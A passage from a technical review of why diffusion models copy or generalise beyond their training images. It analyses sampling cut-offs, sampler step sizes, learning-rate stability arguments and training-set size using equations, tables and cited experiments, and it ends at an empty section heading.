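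The objection is right about what the theoretical test measures, but it relies on two theorems that need different amounts of data. The blurring theorem holds for any number of training examples n. The first theorem, for bounded data, needs n of order exp(O(d)/ε), where d is the full number of pixels. With that much data, the noise at the cut-off covers many neighbouring examples, so nobody could tell which one a sample came from. Calling the sample a replica then describes how it was generated more than what it contains. In the two-dimensional experiment, the clusters were visible, so the samples did not yet follow the Gaussian closely.

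*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* locates the boundary between these two situations. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) defines a collapse time, below which the empirical score pulls each sample towards a single training example. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) explains the criterion in terms of volume. Noise turns each training example into a small cloud. The collapse happens when the n clouds together, if they did not overlap, would take up about as much volume as the noised true distribution. For Gaussian data with unit variance in d* directions, this gives

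n = (1 + 1/σ²)^(d*/2).

With d* = 30 and n = 50,000, the collapse happens at σ ≈ 0.97, when the noise is almost as large as the variation in the data. Delaying it until σ = 0.14, which corresponds to ε = 0.01, would require roughly 4 × 10²⁵ examples. That is close to the minimum in the stability proof because both calculations determine how many examples are needed for the noise clouds around them to overlap.

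This reconciles the stability theorem with the objection. At noise levels above the collapse, many examples share the weight at each noisy point, so replacing one of them changes the empirical score very little. Below the collapse, one example holds nearly all the weight, so replacing it changes the score completely, and a sampler that stops there returns a noisy version of that example. The bounds of Dodson and colleagues imply that image samplers stop far below the collapse.

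Trained networks do not follow the empirical score exactly, so they might behave differently. Wu and colleagues write that the last reverse steps play a key role in memorisation, which could suggest that skipping them would help. But in the experiment by Dodson and colleagues, switching to a non-copying network below σ = 0.14 did not prevent the copying. If a non-copying network cannot undo the copying at that stage, stopping there is unlikely to undo it either.

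A much larger cut-off would blur the copies but greatly reduce image quality. In the one-dimensional test, noise could move a number only along the line on which the data lie. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if the surface on which the images lie has 30 dimensions, only about 1% of the noise's variance goes along it, and the rest appears as grain. A final denoising step could remove the grain, but with the empirical score it would also bring back the training image.

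Leftover noise can also make the usual test miss copies. Suppose a training image is 20 away from its nearest neighbour (two random CIFAR-10 images are about 39 apart). Noise with σ = 0.14 moves the image by about 7.8, which leaves it 21.5 from the neighbour. The ratio of these two distances is 0.36, just above the threshold of 1/3, so the test would count what is plainly a grainy copy as new. Anyone who uses the test to judge a large cut-off should denoise the samples first.

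Other researchers change the score instead of stopping early. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a regularisation constant to the formula for the empirical score and finds that larger values reduce the collapse onto a set of 20 points. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* uses 10,000 images and raises the temperature of the softmax weights to spread the weight over more examples. This delayed the point at which one image first held over 95% of the weight, and at a temperature of 1,000 no image ever did.

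Establishing a small δ for a real network would still provide useful evidence, because it would show that training on an example has little effect, on average, on the score near it. But the model could still depend heavily on a few unusual images, which are often the ones that raise privacy concerns. Farghly and colleagues leave bounds on memorisation and privacy to future work.

### Cut-offs in statistical theory

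Statisticians have also used the cut-off in proofs about how fast diffusion models can learn a distribution. These proofs often measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. When samples are compared with clean data in this way, the leftover noise counts as an error because it moves each sample by an amount proportional to √ε. The cut-off therefore has to shrink as n grows, or this term would dominate the error. Farghly and colleagues instead compare samples with the true distribution after noising it to time ε, so the leftover noise does not count as an error.

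Oko and colleagues study data with a density of smoothness α, roughly the number of derivatives it has, in d dimensions. The best error that any method can guarantee is of order n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)). They set √ε equal to this, which gives

ε = n^(−2(α+1)/(2α+d)),

and show that a diffusion model nearly reaches the best possible error. When they measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, they only need ε to be some fixed power of 1/n.

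The formula for ε makes little sense for images if d is the number of pixels. With d = 3,072, α = 2 and n = 50,000, and ignoring constants, ε is 0.98. For data of unit variance, noise would then make up 86% of the variance of a sample. *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis, 2024) derives the same formula with the intrinsic dimension d* in place of d, apart from a logarithmic factor. With d* = 30, ε falls to 0.15 and the share of noise to about 26%. The sample would still look bad, but ε would no longer increase with the number of pixels.

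The proofs can't rely on these cut-offs to prevent copying. The next table compares the noise at the cut-off with the typical gap between training examples, again for α = 2 and n = 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. It also gives the bandwidth a kernel density estimate would need.

| Length | Formula | d* = 4 | d* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between training examples | n^(−1/d*) | 0.07 | 0.70 |
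| Noise at the cut-off, √ε | n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d*)) | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Bandwidth of a kernel density estimate | n^(−1/(2α+d*)) | 0.26 | 0.73 |

When d* is above 2, the noise at the cut-off shrinks faster than the gaps as n grows, so a sampler that followed the empirical score down to this cut-off would produce recognisable noisy copies. Getting an accurate distribution from the empirical score would require stopping at roughly the kernel bandwidth, where the noise is much larger when d* is small.

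The proofs avoid copying by restricting the network. Oko and colleagues allow about n^(d/(2α+d)) nonzero weights, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 4 and α = 2 that is √n, or roughly 220 weights for 50,000 examples, far too few to store the data. Azangulov and colleagues use many small networks, each covering one patch of the surface. Developers of image models don't restrict their networks in these ways, and the large U-Nets that Favero and colleagues studied copied training data when trained for long enough.

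Fast rates are some evidence of novelty. When d* is at least 3, the training set is only within about n^(−1/d*) of the true distribution, so a model that gets closer than this must do more than replay its examples. Marion and Wu acknowledge this argument but doubt that it explains why practical models succeed, partly because standard networks have the capacity to memorise their training data.

For d* of 1 or 2 the argument fails altogether, because the training set is already about as close to the true distribution as any estimate can be, with an error of about n^(−1/2). In this case Azangulov and colleagues use the empirical score instead of training a network. They stop at the cut-off and reach nearly the best possible rate with samples that are training points plus a little noise.

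By contrast, the theorem of Farghly and colleagues assumes almost nothing about the network and holds for any sufficiently small ε, but its bound does not improve when the data are smooth, and its constant is enormous when ε is small. To turn the theorem into a guarantee about samples, they also have to choose the sampler's step sizes.

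## Can a coarse sampler improve generalisation?

Farghly and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a whole diffusion model, including its sampler. Increasing the sampler's step size lowers this bound up to a point, because larger steps make the samples depend less on individual training examples but also follow the reverse process less accurately. The evidence so far is the bound and a test on 40 numbers. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of steps in a trained image model and counted the copies of training images.

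### Solving the reverse process in steps

The exact reverse process updates the score continuously, which no computer can do. The Euler–Maruyama method, the simplest way to simulate a random process, cuts it into steps of length h and holds the score s fixed during each one:

x_new = x + h[x + 2s(x, t)] + √(2h) z,

where z is fresh Gaussian noise. The longer the step, the more out of date the score becomes before the next update.

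Farghly and colleagues analyse a variant of this method that is easier to follow in terms of the denoiser D. In the form x = y + σz, a step from noise level σ down to σ′ gives

x′ = r x + (1 − r) D(x; σ) + σ′√(1 − r) z, with r = σ′²/σ².

The sampler treats the denoiser's output as the clean example, then draws a point at the lower noise level consistent with both that output and the current point.

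The step sizes come from earlier work by Benton and colleagues. Between the starting time T and diffusion time 1, every step has length κ. Below 1, every step divides the remaining diffusion time by 1 + κ, so the steps shrink geometrically as the noise disappears. With T = 5 and κ = 1, the sampler visits the times 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The number of steps is

(T − 1)/κ + ln(1/ε)/ln(1 + κ),

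rounded down. For T = 5 and a cut-off of ε = 0.001, this gives 40 + 72.5, or 112 steps, at κ = 0.1, and 4 + 9.97, or 13 steps, at κ = 1.

### Why larger steps might prevent copying

Each step uses the score at its starting time. If the last step ends exactly at ε, it begins at (1 + κ)ε, so the sampler never evaluates the score closer to zero noise than that. Larger steps therefore skip the lowest noise levels, where the empirical score depends most on single examples. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) offers some support for focusing on these levels by arguing that a model needs to memorise its training set only at low noise.

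If the training points are −1 and +1, a sampler that takes its last estimate at a high enough noise level can end between them instead of reproducing one. At x = 0.2, for example, the denoiser returns 0.98 when σ = 0.3, 0.66 when σ = 0.5 and 0.20 when σ = 1.

The next table shows the size of this effect with T = 5 and ε = 0.001. The fifth column gives the spread of the samples, relative to the true spread, when the data follow a standard normal distribution and the sampler has the exact population score. Any shortfall comes from the step size alone. The last column gives the share of runs whose final denoised estimate lies between −0.9 and +0.9 when the sampler uses the empirical score of the training points −1 and +1.

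| κ | Steps | Last time the score is used | Noise σ at that time | Spread with population score | Estimates between the training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 112 | 0.0012 | 0.05 | 97% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 13 | 0.0039 | 0.09 | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 63% | about 0.1% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.33 | 30% | 37% |

At κ = 1, the last score time is 0.0039 rather than 0.002 because 13 steps end slightly short of ε. Rounding down therefore leaves a little more noise in the samples, which is separate from the effect of skipping low noise levels.

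In this example, coarser steps make the sampler inaccurate long before they make it produce new samples. With five steps, almost every run still ends at −1 or +1 with slight noise, although the same steps would make samples from the population score much too narrow. With two steps, more than a third of the estimates are new, but the sampler is very inaccurate. Two training points this far apart are a hard case because blending them takes a lot of noise. Closer points would blend at lower noise, so the benefit of coarse steps depends on how closely the training examples are packed.

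### The bound

Farghly and colleagues measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, noised to time ε, to the distribution of the samples. Averaged over training sets, and up to constants, it is at most

G + √B (1 + κ)^(−d*) + (B/V)(1 + κ)^(−2d*) + κ(1 + κ) d* ln²(1/ε) + d e^(−2T),

with B = (V/ρ)(V/(ρn²) + G)^c ε^(−d*).

In the stability theorem, d* is the intrinsic dimension of the data, ρ is the data's minimum density, V is the part of the loss that no model can remove, c is any exponent below 1, and G is the gap between the best available function and the empirical score.

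The first term, G, is zero if the model can match the empirical score exactly. The next two terms come from score stability. They shrink as κ grows, because the two learned scores are now compared from noise level (1 + κ)ε instead of from ε. The fourth term is the discretisation error, which grows with κ. The last term arises because the sampler starts from pure noise, while the data at time T still contain a little signal, and it is negligible when T is large.

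Suppose d* = 4, n = 1,000,000, ε = 0.001, ρ = 1, G = 0, V = d*/(2ε) and c is close to 1. If we ignore the hidden constants and the last term, the bound has these values.

| κ | Stability terms | Discretisation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,299 | 21 | 2,320 |
| 0.5 | 473 | 143 | 616 |
| 1 | 133 | 382 | 515 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,145 | 1,170 |

The sum has a minimum slightly below κ = 1. The proof in the paper's appendix supports exponents on (1 + κ) only half as large as those stated, so coarse steps help less. With the smaller exponents, the minimum is still near κ = 1 but about twice as high.

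A divergence in the hundreds gives almost no information about sample quality. The discretisation term is especially loose. For one-dimensional data at κ = 1, it equals 95, but the true divergence of the samplers in the first table, which use the population score, is about 0.05 at the same κ. (Normally distributed data are unbounded, so they fall outside the theorem's assumptions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.) The bound gives a reason to expect a best step size, but it is too loose to help a developer choose one.

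A corollary picks the best κ and distinguishes two cases. If B is at most ln²(1/ε), there is enough data for the stability terms to be small already, and the bound is of order √B + B/V. Coarse steps are then unnecessary. If B is larger, the bound is of order

ln(1/ε) B^(1/(2(d*+1))) + (1/V + d*) ln²(1/ε) B^(1/(d*+1)) + d e^(−2T).

In this second case, where coarse steps matter, B is above 1, so the middle term exceeds d* ln²(1/ε). At ε = 0.001 this lower bound is about 48d*, where d* is the intrinsic dimension. More data reduces the term slowly. With G = 0 and c close to 1, halving it takes about 6 times as many examples when d* = 4 and about 46,000 times as many when d* = 30.

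Farghly and colleagues' bound relies on a good choice of steps rather than on a restricted network and a specific cut-off. They consider this an advantage because developers usually tune the steps anyway.

### Two conditions

The theorem assumes that the developer trains the score only at the times the sampler uses, with equal weight on each. Ho, Jain and Abbeel trained their 2020 diffusion model this way. Karras and colleagues train over a continuous range of noise levels and choose the sampler's steps afterwards, so their method does not meet the condition. As with the cut-off, the choice of training times and their weighting does not affect the exact minimiser, but it can affect a real network, which uses the same parameters at all noise levels.

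The theorem also requires κ to be at most 1/(4ε), which keeps the last score time below roughly 0.25. This is restrictive for data like images. In the Gaussian example with d* = 30 and 50,000 examples, the collapse onto single training examples happens at σ ≈ 0.97, a diffusion time of about 0.33, so every sampler the theorem covers evaluates the score at least once below that time. New samples could still arise if errors in earlier steps moved the point somewhere atypical, as in the two-step run above, but those errors also reduce fidelity.

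### The test on 40 numbers

Farghly and colleagues also varied the step size in the test where they varied the cut-off, which used the empirical score of 40 numbers. They varied κ from 0.01 to 10,000 and the number of steps from 1 to 10,000, and measured the divergence from the true distribution. Both curves were U-shaped, so an intermediate number of steps gave the best results, and adding more steps made the samples worse.

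Changing the step size κ had a modest effect on the divergence, which stayed roughly between 0.16 and 0.24. Varying the cut-off ε mattered more in this test, with the divergence ranging from about 0.06 to 0.18.

The test also favours coarse steps because its data points are closer together than those in any set of images. Among 40 draws from a standard normal distribution, neighbours near the middle are about 0.06 apart. With ε = 0.001 and κ = 1, the noise at the last score evaluation is 0.09, so the denoiser averages over several neighbours and returns values between them. As with the cut-off, a lower divergence does not show that the samples are new.

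### Step size as an error to minimise

Most theory about samplers has no place for a beneficial error. As Farghly and colleagues describe them, the usual convergence bounds, including that of Benton and colleagues, have the form

distribution error ≲ score error + discretisation error,

where the second part goes to zero as the steps get finer. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) extends this approach to training. Its bound on the total variation distance has separate terms for the step size, for learning from a finite sample and for incomplete optimisation, and smaller steps can only reduce the first. *Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (2026) derives formulas for the error of Euler–Maruyama sampling when the steps are small, and uses them to choose noise schedules and the amount of injected noise for a given number of steps. For Gaussian data, the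 formulas show how the best settings depend on the covariance of the data, and the predicted trends match those in image sampling.

These results are compatible with a best step size above zero. Farghly and colleagues start from a convergence bound of the usual form, but they average the score error over the times the sampler uses, so changing the steps changes both parts of the bound. Finer steps are better if the learned score is close to the population score at every noise level, because there is then nothing to gain from avoiding low noise, but if it is close to the empirical score, they bring the samples closer to the training set. Coarse sampling can therefore help only by compensating for an overfitted score, and it is less useful for a model whose developer stopped training before τ_mem.

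### Evidence from image models

The closest evidence comes from distillation, where developers train a fast "student" network to imitate a slower "teacher". Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, studied students that turn pure noise into an image in a single evaluation. Consistency distillation trains the student to give the same output at neighbouring points on the teacher's sampling path.

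Jiang and Zou trained teacher models on 3,000 to 6,000 CIFAR-10 images until the models copied training images. By the distance-ratio test, between 3.7% and 5.9% of the teachers' samples were copies, compared with at most 0.02% of the one-step students' samples, at similar FID. The difference was also large on the feature-similarity test that Marion and Wu use. Jiang and Zou separately compared two-step students with teachers sampled with injected noise. The table shows the copy rates on the similarity test.

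| Training images | Teacher, deterministic | Student, one step | Teacher, stochastic | Student, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 21.7% | 2.8% | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| 4,000 | 18.3% | 0.7% | 39.9% | 27.1% |
| 5,000 | 21.6% | 1.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| 6,000 | 17.7% | 0.4% | 33.1% | 11.1% |

Two-step students copied between 9 and 40 times as often as one-step students. This is consistent with fewer steps leading to less copying, but Jiang and Zou did not design the comparison to test that, and the networks in the two halves of the table may come from different checkpoints. The teachers copied more with stochastic than with deterministic sampling, but the same caution applies to that result.

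Jiang and Zou credit distillation rather than the sampler, because the two-step students mostly copied less than teachers that also sampled stochastically, although the two rates on the similarity test were about equal with 3,000 images. Using the random-feature model of Bonnaire and colleagues, they argue that distillation mainly updates the modes that training examples share. When they divided the teacher's path more finely during distillation, using 36 noise levels instead of 12, the share of the student's samples that were copies fell from 4.9% to 2.5%, and FID improved from 29.1 to 17.6. If coarseness itself prevented copying, one might expect the finer grid to increase it, although this grid affects how the student learns rather than how it samples.

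In another experiment, Jiang and Zou used progressive distillation, which repeatedly halves the number of sampling steps. Copies made up 10% of a teacher model's samples but only 0.5% of its student's. However, the student's images were much worse, with an FID of 43.7 compared with 22.7 for the teacher.

A poor solver can also damage a copy without turning it into a new image. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its default solver at the time, PNDM, combines the network's outputs from several steps to predict the next one. On prompts whose training images the model had memorised, PNDM often became numerically unstable and produced visibly broken pictures. DDIM, a simpler deterministic solver, could produce plausible pictures from such prompts, though its internal updates were also abnormal. The paper attributes the instability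 to unusually large network outputs on memorised prompts, which guidance towards the prompt amplifies. If a count of copies missed the broken pictures, the solver would seem to produce more new images when it had only damaged copies.

The theorem also covers only samplers that inject noise, not deterministic solvers such as DDIM. Farghly and colleagues leave the deterministic reverse process to future work. This is a large gap, because developers who want few steps often use deterministic solvers, including the 35-evaluation sampler of Karras and colleagues.

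Avoiding the lowest noise levels may also not be enough in image models. Dodson and colleagues found that intermediate noise, with σ between 0.14 and 8.4, determined whether their network's samples became copies. A sampler with κ = 1 still evaluates the score at least six times in that range. In text-to-image models, copying can begin even earlier. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) assumes that the network's predictions are bounded and statistically optimal. It proves that if the training loss on a prompt and its image is low enough, the network's prediction from that prompt reproduces the image with high probability at the first denoising step. Even a one-step sampler could therefore return the training image for such a prompt.

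## How does a large learning rate keep a model from copying?

The learning rate sets the optimiser's step size, so it affects what the network learns, whereas the sampler's step size can only compensate for a score that is already overfitted. At low noise, the empirical score changes so sharply between neighbouring training examples that a network matching it is very sensitive to small changes in its parameters. Gradient descent with a large learning rate overshoots at such a point and can't settle there. Wu and colleagues proved a version of this for one-dimensional data. Their theorem rules out an exact match with the empirical score, which is a much weaker result than showing that the network can't copy training examples.

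### Where gradient descent can settle

Take a loss with a single parameter θ, L(θ) = λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so one step with learning rate η gives

θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 5, the factor 1 − ηλ is 0.5, and θ halves at every step. With λ = 15 the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but still lands half as far away. With λ = 25 it is −1.5, each overshoot is larger than the last, and after ten steps θ is about 58 times as far out as it started. Gradient descent settles only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means

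λ < 2/η.

With many parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along different axes, and the largest is the sharpness. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, so gradient descent stays nearby only if the sharpness is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Researchers call a minimum that meets this condition linearly stable. Doubling the learning rate halves the maximum sharpness at which training can settle. Gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, has no such limit.

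### Why matching the empirical score requires a sharp minimum

Wu and colleagues study a network that outputs the score of one-dimensional data at a fixed noise level. They write a noisy point as μy + σz, where μ = e^(−t) is close to 1 at low noise. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Each unit's contribution is flat on one side of a point and sloped on the other, so the network's output consists of straight pieces joined at kinks.

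At low noise, the empirical score looks like a sawtooth. It falls with a slope of about −1/σ² through each training point, because it pulls noisy points back from both sides. Between two neighbouring training points it rises again as the pull switches from the left one to the right one. If the neighbours are 0.01 apart and σ is 0.001, the slope is about −1 million at each of them and +24 million halfway between.

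The total variation of the slope measures this bending. It adds up all the changes in slope from left to right, giving more weight to the middle of the data. Once σ is small enough compared with the smallest gap Δ between training points, this total variation is at least of order 1/σ⁴ for the empirical score.

A network that fits less precisely must still bend a lot. If its loss is below 1/(16nσ²), its output must fall steeply through every training point and rise again before the next, which takes a total variation of at least μn²Δ/(2¹¹σ²). A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1/σ², so with n = 20 training points, the threshold is 1/320 of that loss.

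Large kinks make the minimum sharp because training can move them. A kink's position depends on the unit's bias, a trained parameter. A small change in the bias changes the output for every input on the unit's active side, in proportion to the unit's weight. A kink with a large change in slope needs a large weight, so moving it has a large effect on the loss. Wu and colleagues prove that the sharpness is at least 4/m times the total variation, apart from terms that vanish as the loss goes to zero. Their optimiser multiplies the gradient by mη, so a stable minimum has a sharpness of at most 2/(mη). The total variation is therefore at most about 1/(2η), which is too low for a close fit when η is large or σ is small.

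### The theorem and its size

The theorem holds below some noise level that depends on the training set. If the learning rate there satisfies

η > 2¹²σ²/(μn²Δ),

then the loss at every linearly stable minimum exceeds the loss of the empirical score by at least a fixed positive amount. Training cannot settle arbitrarily close to the empirical score.

For n = 20, Δ = 0.01, σ = 0.001 and μ close to 1, the threshold is 4,096 × 0.000001/(400 × 0.01), or about 0.001. Halving σ reduces it to a quarter, about 0.00026. Because of the factor m, these values are not comparable with the usual settings for image models. With 1,000 units, each step at η = 0.001 subtracts the whole gradient.

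The example shows how the threshold scales, but σ = 0.001 is still too high for the guarantee to apply. To meet the proof's conditions with these numbers, σ must be below roughly 0.0001, where the threshold is about 0.00001. The guaranteed excess loss at that noise level is below 10⁻⁹⁰, whereas a network that outputs zero has a loss of 10⁸, so in practice the theorem rules out only a perfect fit.

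Most of this looseness comes from one term in the proof, which allows for extra curvature from kinks where the network fits poorly. The term contains the largest weight the network may use, which the proof requires to be at least 1/σ⁶. If the term were negligible, the same argument would give an excess loss of about 1/(16nσ²), or roughly 310,000 in this example. The model would then be far from the empirical score, but nobody has proved this.

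A model can also copy without matching the empirical score everywhere. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) considers a process that follows the learned score at a fixed noise level. If the model fits perfectly within a small ball around each training point, those points are stable points of the process, whatever the model does elsewhere.

### Experiments with Gaussian data

Wu and colleagues tested the effect on networks with 1,000 ReLU units. They trained for longer at smaller learning rates, roughly in inverse proportion, so that a small rate did not simply mean less training. This helps to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of early stopping.

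They first trained on 20 draws from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution. As they lowered the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05, the learned score came closer to the empirical score. At the lower of two noise levels, a close match required a smaller rate. Over 30 runs, the excess loss was greater at larger rates, and the same happened with ten-dimensional data. Sharpness at the end of training was lower at larger rates, as it must be if the argument is right.

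These runs support the mechanism but do not test the threshold. In the runs with reported sharpness, the noise level σ was 0.57, while the closest two of 20 normal draws are typically about 0.01 apart. The theorem doesn't apply when the noise is so much larger than this gap, and its formula would give a threshold of about 400, hundreds of times the largest learning rate used. The learning rate can therefore matter in conditions the theorem does not cover.

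The researchers trained a model on 10 points in the plane and generated samples by running the full reverse process. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a million passes through the data, the samples clustered around the training points, much as they do with the exact empirical score. With a rate of 2 and 20,000 passes, the samples spread out like the true distribution. The researchers confirmed this with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. As the learning rate rose, the samples moved away from those of the empirical score and towards draws from a Gaussian fitted to the 10 points.

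Finally, Wu and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.5 and raised the dimension of the data from 2 to 1,000. The samples resembled the training points less as the dimension grew, and at 400 dimensions they looked Gaussian. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the wider spacing of points in high dimensions. But they did not try a smaller rate in 400 dimensions, and they used 50,000 passes throughout, so the network may just have learned more slowly. The discrepancy measure is also less informative in 400 dimensions, because it compares points over distances of about 1, while two random points were about 57 apart.

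### Fewer copies, but not necessarily better samples

The Gaussian samples follow from the limit on bending. As η grows, a stable network has to bend less, so it approaches a linear function. The best linear score generates a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training set, as in the linear models that Merger and Goldt analysed.

The true distribution was Gaussian in all of these experiments, so the large-learning-rate limit was close to the right answer by construction. Suppose instead that the data form two clusters, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. About half the samples from a Gaussian fitted to them would fall between −0.7 and +0.7, where only about 0.1% of the true data lie. None of those samples would be copies, but they would be useless.

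Total variation includes bends in the score caused by single training examples and bends caused by real gaps between clusters, so a large learning rate can suppress both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee better samples at larger rates, but Marion and Wu found in CIFAR-10 experiments that larger rates improved the best quality reached before copying.

### What the network predicts

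Many image models, like the network in the two-dimensional experiment, predict the noise instead of the score, and others predict the clean example. The noise estimate is −σ times the score, so its bends are only σ times as large as the score's. The bends in an estimate of the clean example are about σ² times as large as the score's. With n = 20 and Δ = 0.01, the same argument gives the following learning rate thresholds for these outputs.

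| Noise σ | Network outputs the score | Network outputs the noise | Network outputs the clean example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00026 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The protection at low noise is therefore strongest for a network that outputs the score. For one that outputs the clean example, this argument gives no reason to expect extra protection as σ falls, even though the exact minimiser leads to the same samples in all three cases. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) raises the general problem that ordinary Hessian sharpness depends on how one parameterises a network, and uses measures that adjust for parameter size.

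### From one dimension to images

In one dimension, a unit with a kink in the middle of the data is active for about half of the training examples, so moving the kink affects the loss on that entire half. In many dimensions, a unit can be active near just one example, because most points in a high-dimensional cloud are the furthest out in some direction. Changing its bias then affects only one of the n terms in the loss, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, the curvature is 25,000 times smaller than for a unit of equal weight that is active on half of them. A network might therefore store examples one by one without exceeding the sharpness limit.

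Something similar happens in regression, where a network learns to predict a number from each input. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) study two-layer ReLU networks on inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball. They prove that, for stable minima, the gap between training error and true error vanishes as the number of training examples n grows, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and 46,000 times as much in 30.

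They also trained a network with 2,048 units on 512 noisy values of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a learning rate of 0.9, the sharpness stayed around 2.2, the limit for that rate. Yet each unit was active on at most 10% of the data, and the network fitted the noise. Its mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise. With a small learning rate and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the error was 0.055.

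Unlike this regression problem, score matching draws fresh noise around every example during training. But at low noise, the noisy versions of an example stay close together in any one direction, so a single unit can still cover most of them. The regression result is a reason to doubt that the one-dimensional argument applies as strongly to images, even though Wu and colleagues saw less copying as the dimension grew.

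In some networks, flatness also does not distinguish memorising solutions from generalising ones. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs a supervised ReLU example in which the two can have the same average curvature. The memorising solution can also be stable under ordinary gradient descent. The paper concludes that flatness can speed up generalisation without causing it.

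The focus on low noise seems to conflict with the finding by Dodson and colleagues that noise levels between 0.14 and 8.4 determined whether their network copied, but for images the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The proof requires σ to be at most about an eighth of Δ, the smallest gap between any two training points. If the closest images were 20 apart, this condition would allow σ up to 2.5, well inside the range Dodson and colleagues identified. But a single pair of near-duplicates in the training set would make Δ so small that the condition would fail at these noise levels.

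### During training

Marion and Wu stress that the stability argument describes where training ends, and developers usually stop well before then. But the limit on sharpness often takes effect earlier. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) summarises a common finding that sharpness rises during training and then levels off near 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) reports that gradient descent with a fixed learning rate finds solutions whose sharpness is close to 2/η.

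Wu and colleagues' inequality relating sharpness to bending holds for any parameter values, not only at a minimum. So if the sharpness stays near its limit for much of training, the learned score might bend only a limited amount throughout that time. This is plausible but unproven, because the other terms in the inequality are small only when the loss is tiny. Marion and Wu list the effect along the training path as an open question and suggest studying it with central flows, a theory that describes the average path of an optimiser as it oscillates at the edge of stability.

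The 2/η limit needs adjusting for the way developers train image models. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), stochastic training requires a different measure, a curvature averaged over batches, and the limit includes a correction that depends on the optimiser. The sharpness also rises only if it would settle above its starting value.

Wu and colleagues allow the learning rate to vary, provided that it never falls below some minimum, which then replaces η in the theorem. The theorem gives no guarantee if a developer lowers the rate to zero by the end of training.

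The proof also works for gradient descent on the exact loss, so the effect does not require noisy gradients. Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar (2026), in *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon*, instead attribute it to the noise that remains when stochastic gradient descent uses a constant step size. Their mathematical model is highly simplified, and they use "memorisation" to mean a generative model producing nearly the same output for long stretches during training, rather than copying training examples.

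### The number of training examples

Bonnaire and colleagues accept that a finite learning rate can regularise a model, but argue that it is not the main reason why models shift from copying to generating new samples as the training set grows. They point out that this change occurs consistently in models that already have such regularisation. Their theory also predicts that copying starts later with more data even when the learning rate goes to zero, where the limit 2/η excludes nothing.

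Wu and colleagues' formula gives some support to this objection. If n points are drawn uniformly from an interval of length a, the smallest gap Δ is of order a/n². Then n²Δ is about a, and the threshold becomes roughly 2¹²σ²/(μa), which does not depend on n. Wu and colleagues also describe the role of n as unclear.

However, the theory of Bonnaire and colleagues could not have shown this effect of the learning rate even with large steps, because its loss is exactly quadratic in the trained weights. The sharpness is the same everywhere, so any learning rate small enough for training to converge eventually leads to the same minimum. The mechanism of Wu and colleagues requires a network whose kinks can move, which makes some minima sharper than others. Both mechanisms could therefore operate in the same image model.

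In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, ordinary learning rates did not stop models from eventually copying. Either these rates were too small to rule out a copying solution, or U-Nets can copy without becoming too sharp.

Curvature may also limit copying in a way that does depend on the amount of data. In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small image models on a few target images together with other images of the same classes. When the other images in each class were 25 pictures, each repeated 16 times, the models reproduced 80.7% of the targets at least once. With 400 distinct pictures instead, they reproduced 18.0%.

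Learning a target moves the parameters in some direction, and the loss on the other images pulls them back more strongly if its curvature in that direction is high. Yin and colleagues measured a higher curvature for the distinct images than for the repeated ones. Applying the pull from the distinct images to a model trained on the repeated ones lowered the share of its samples that copied a target from 2.5% to 1.6%. Applying the pull from the repeated images to a model trained on the distinct ones raised that share from 0.4% to 1.2%. This pull does not depend on gradient descent overshooting, so it could also limit copying at small learning rates.

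## Do gradient noise and the choice of optimiser matter?

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the linear law for gradient flow on the exactly averaged loss, so copying can start late even when the gradients contain no noise. Real training is noisy, and several theorems show that noise can limit how much a model depends on any one example. But their constants are too large, or their assumptions too far from practice, to explain why image models produce new samples. The choice of optimiser may matter more. Adam changes only the constant in the linear law, while a newer optimiser, Muon, almost removes the dependence on n in a simplified model.

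### Three random draws in each step

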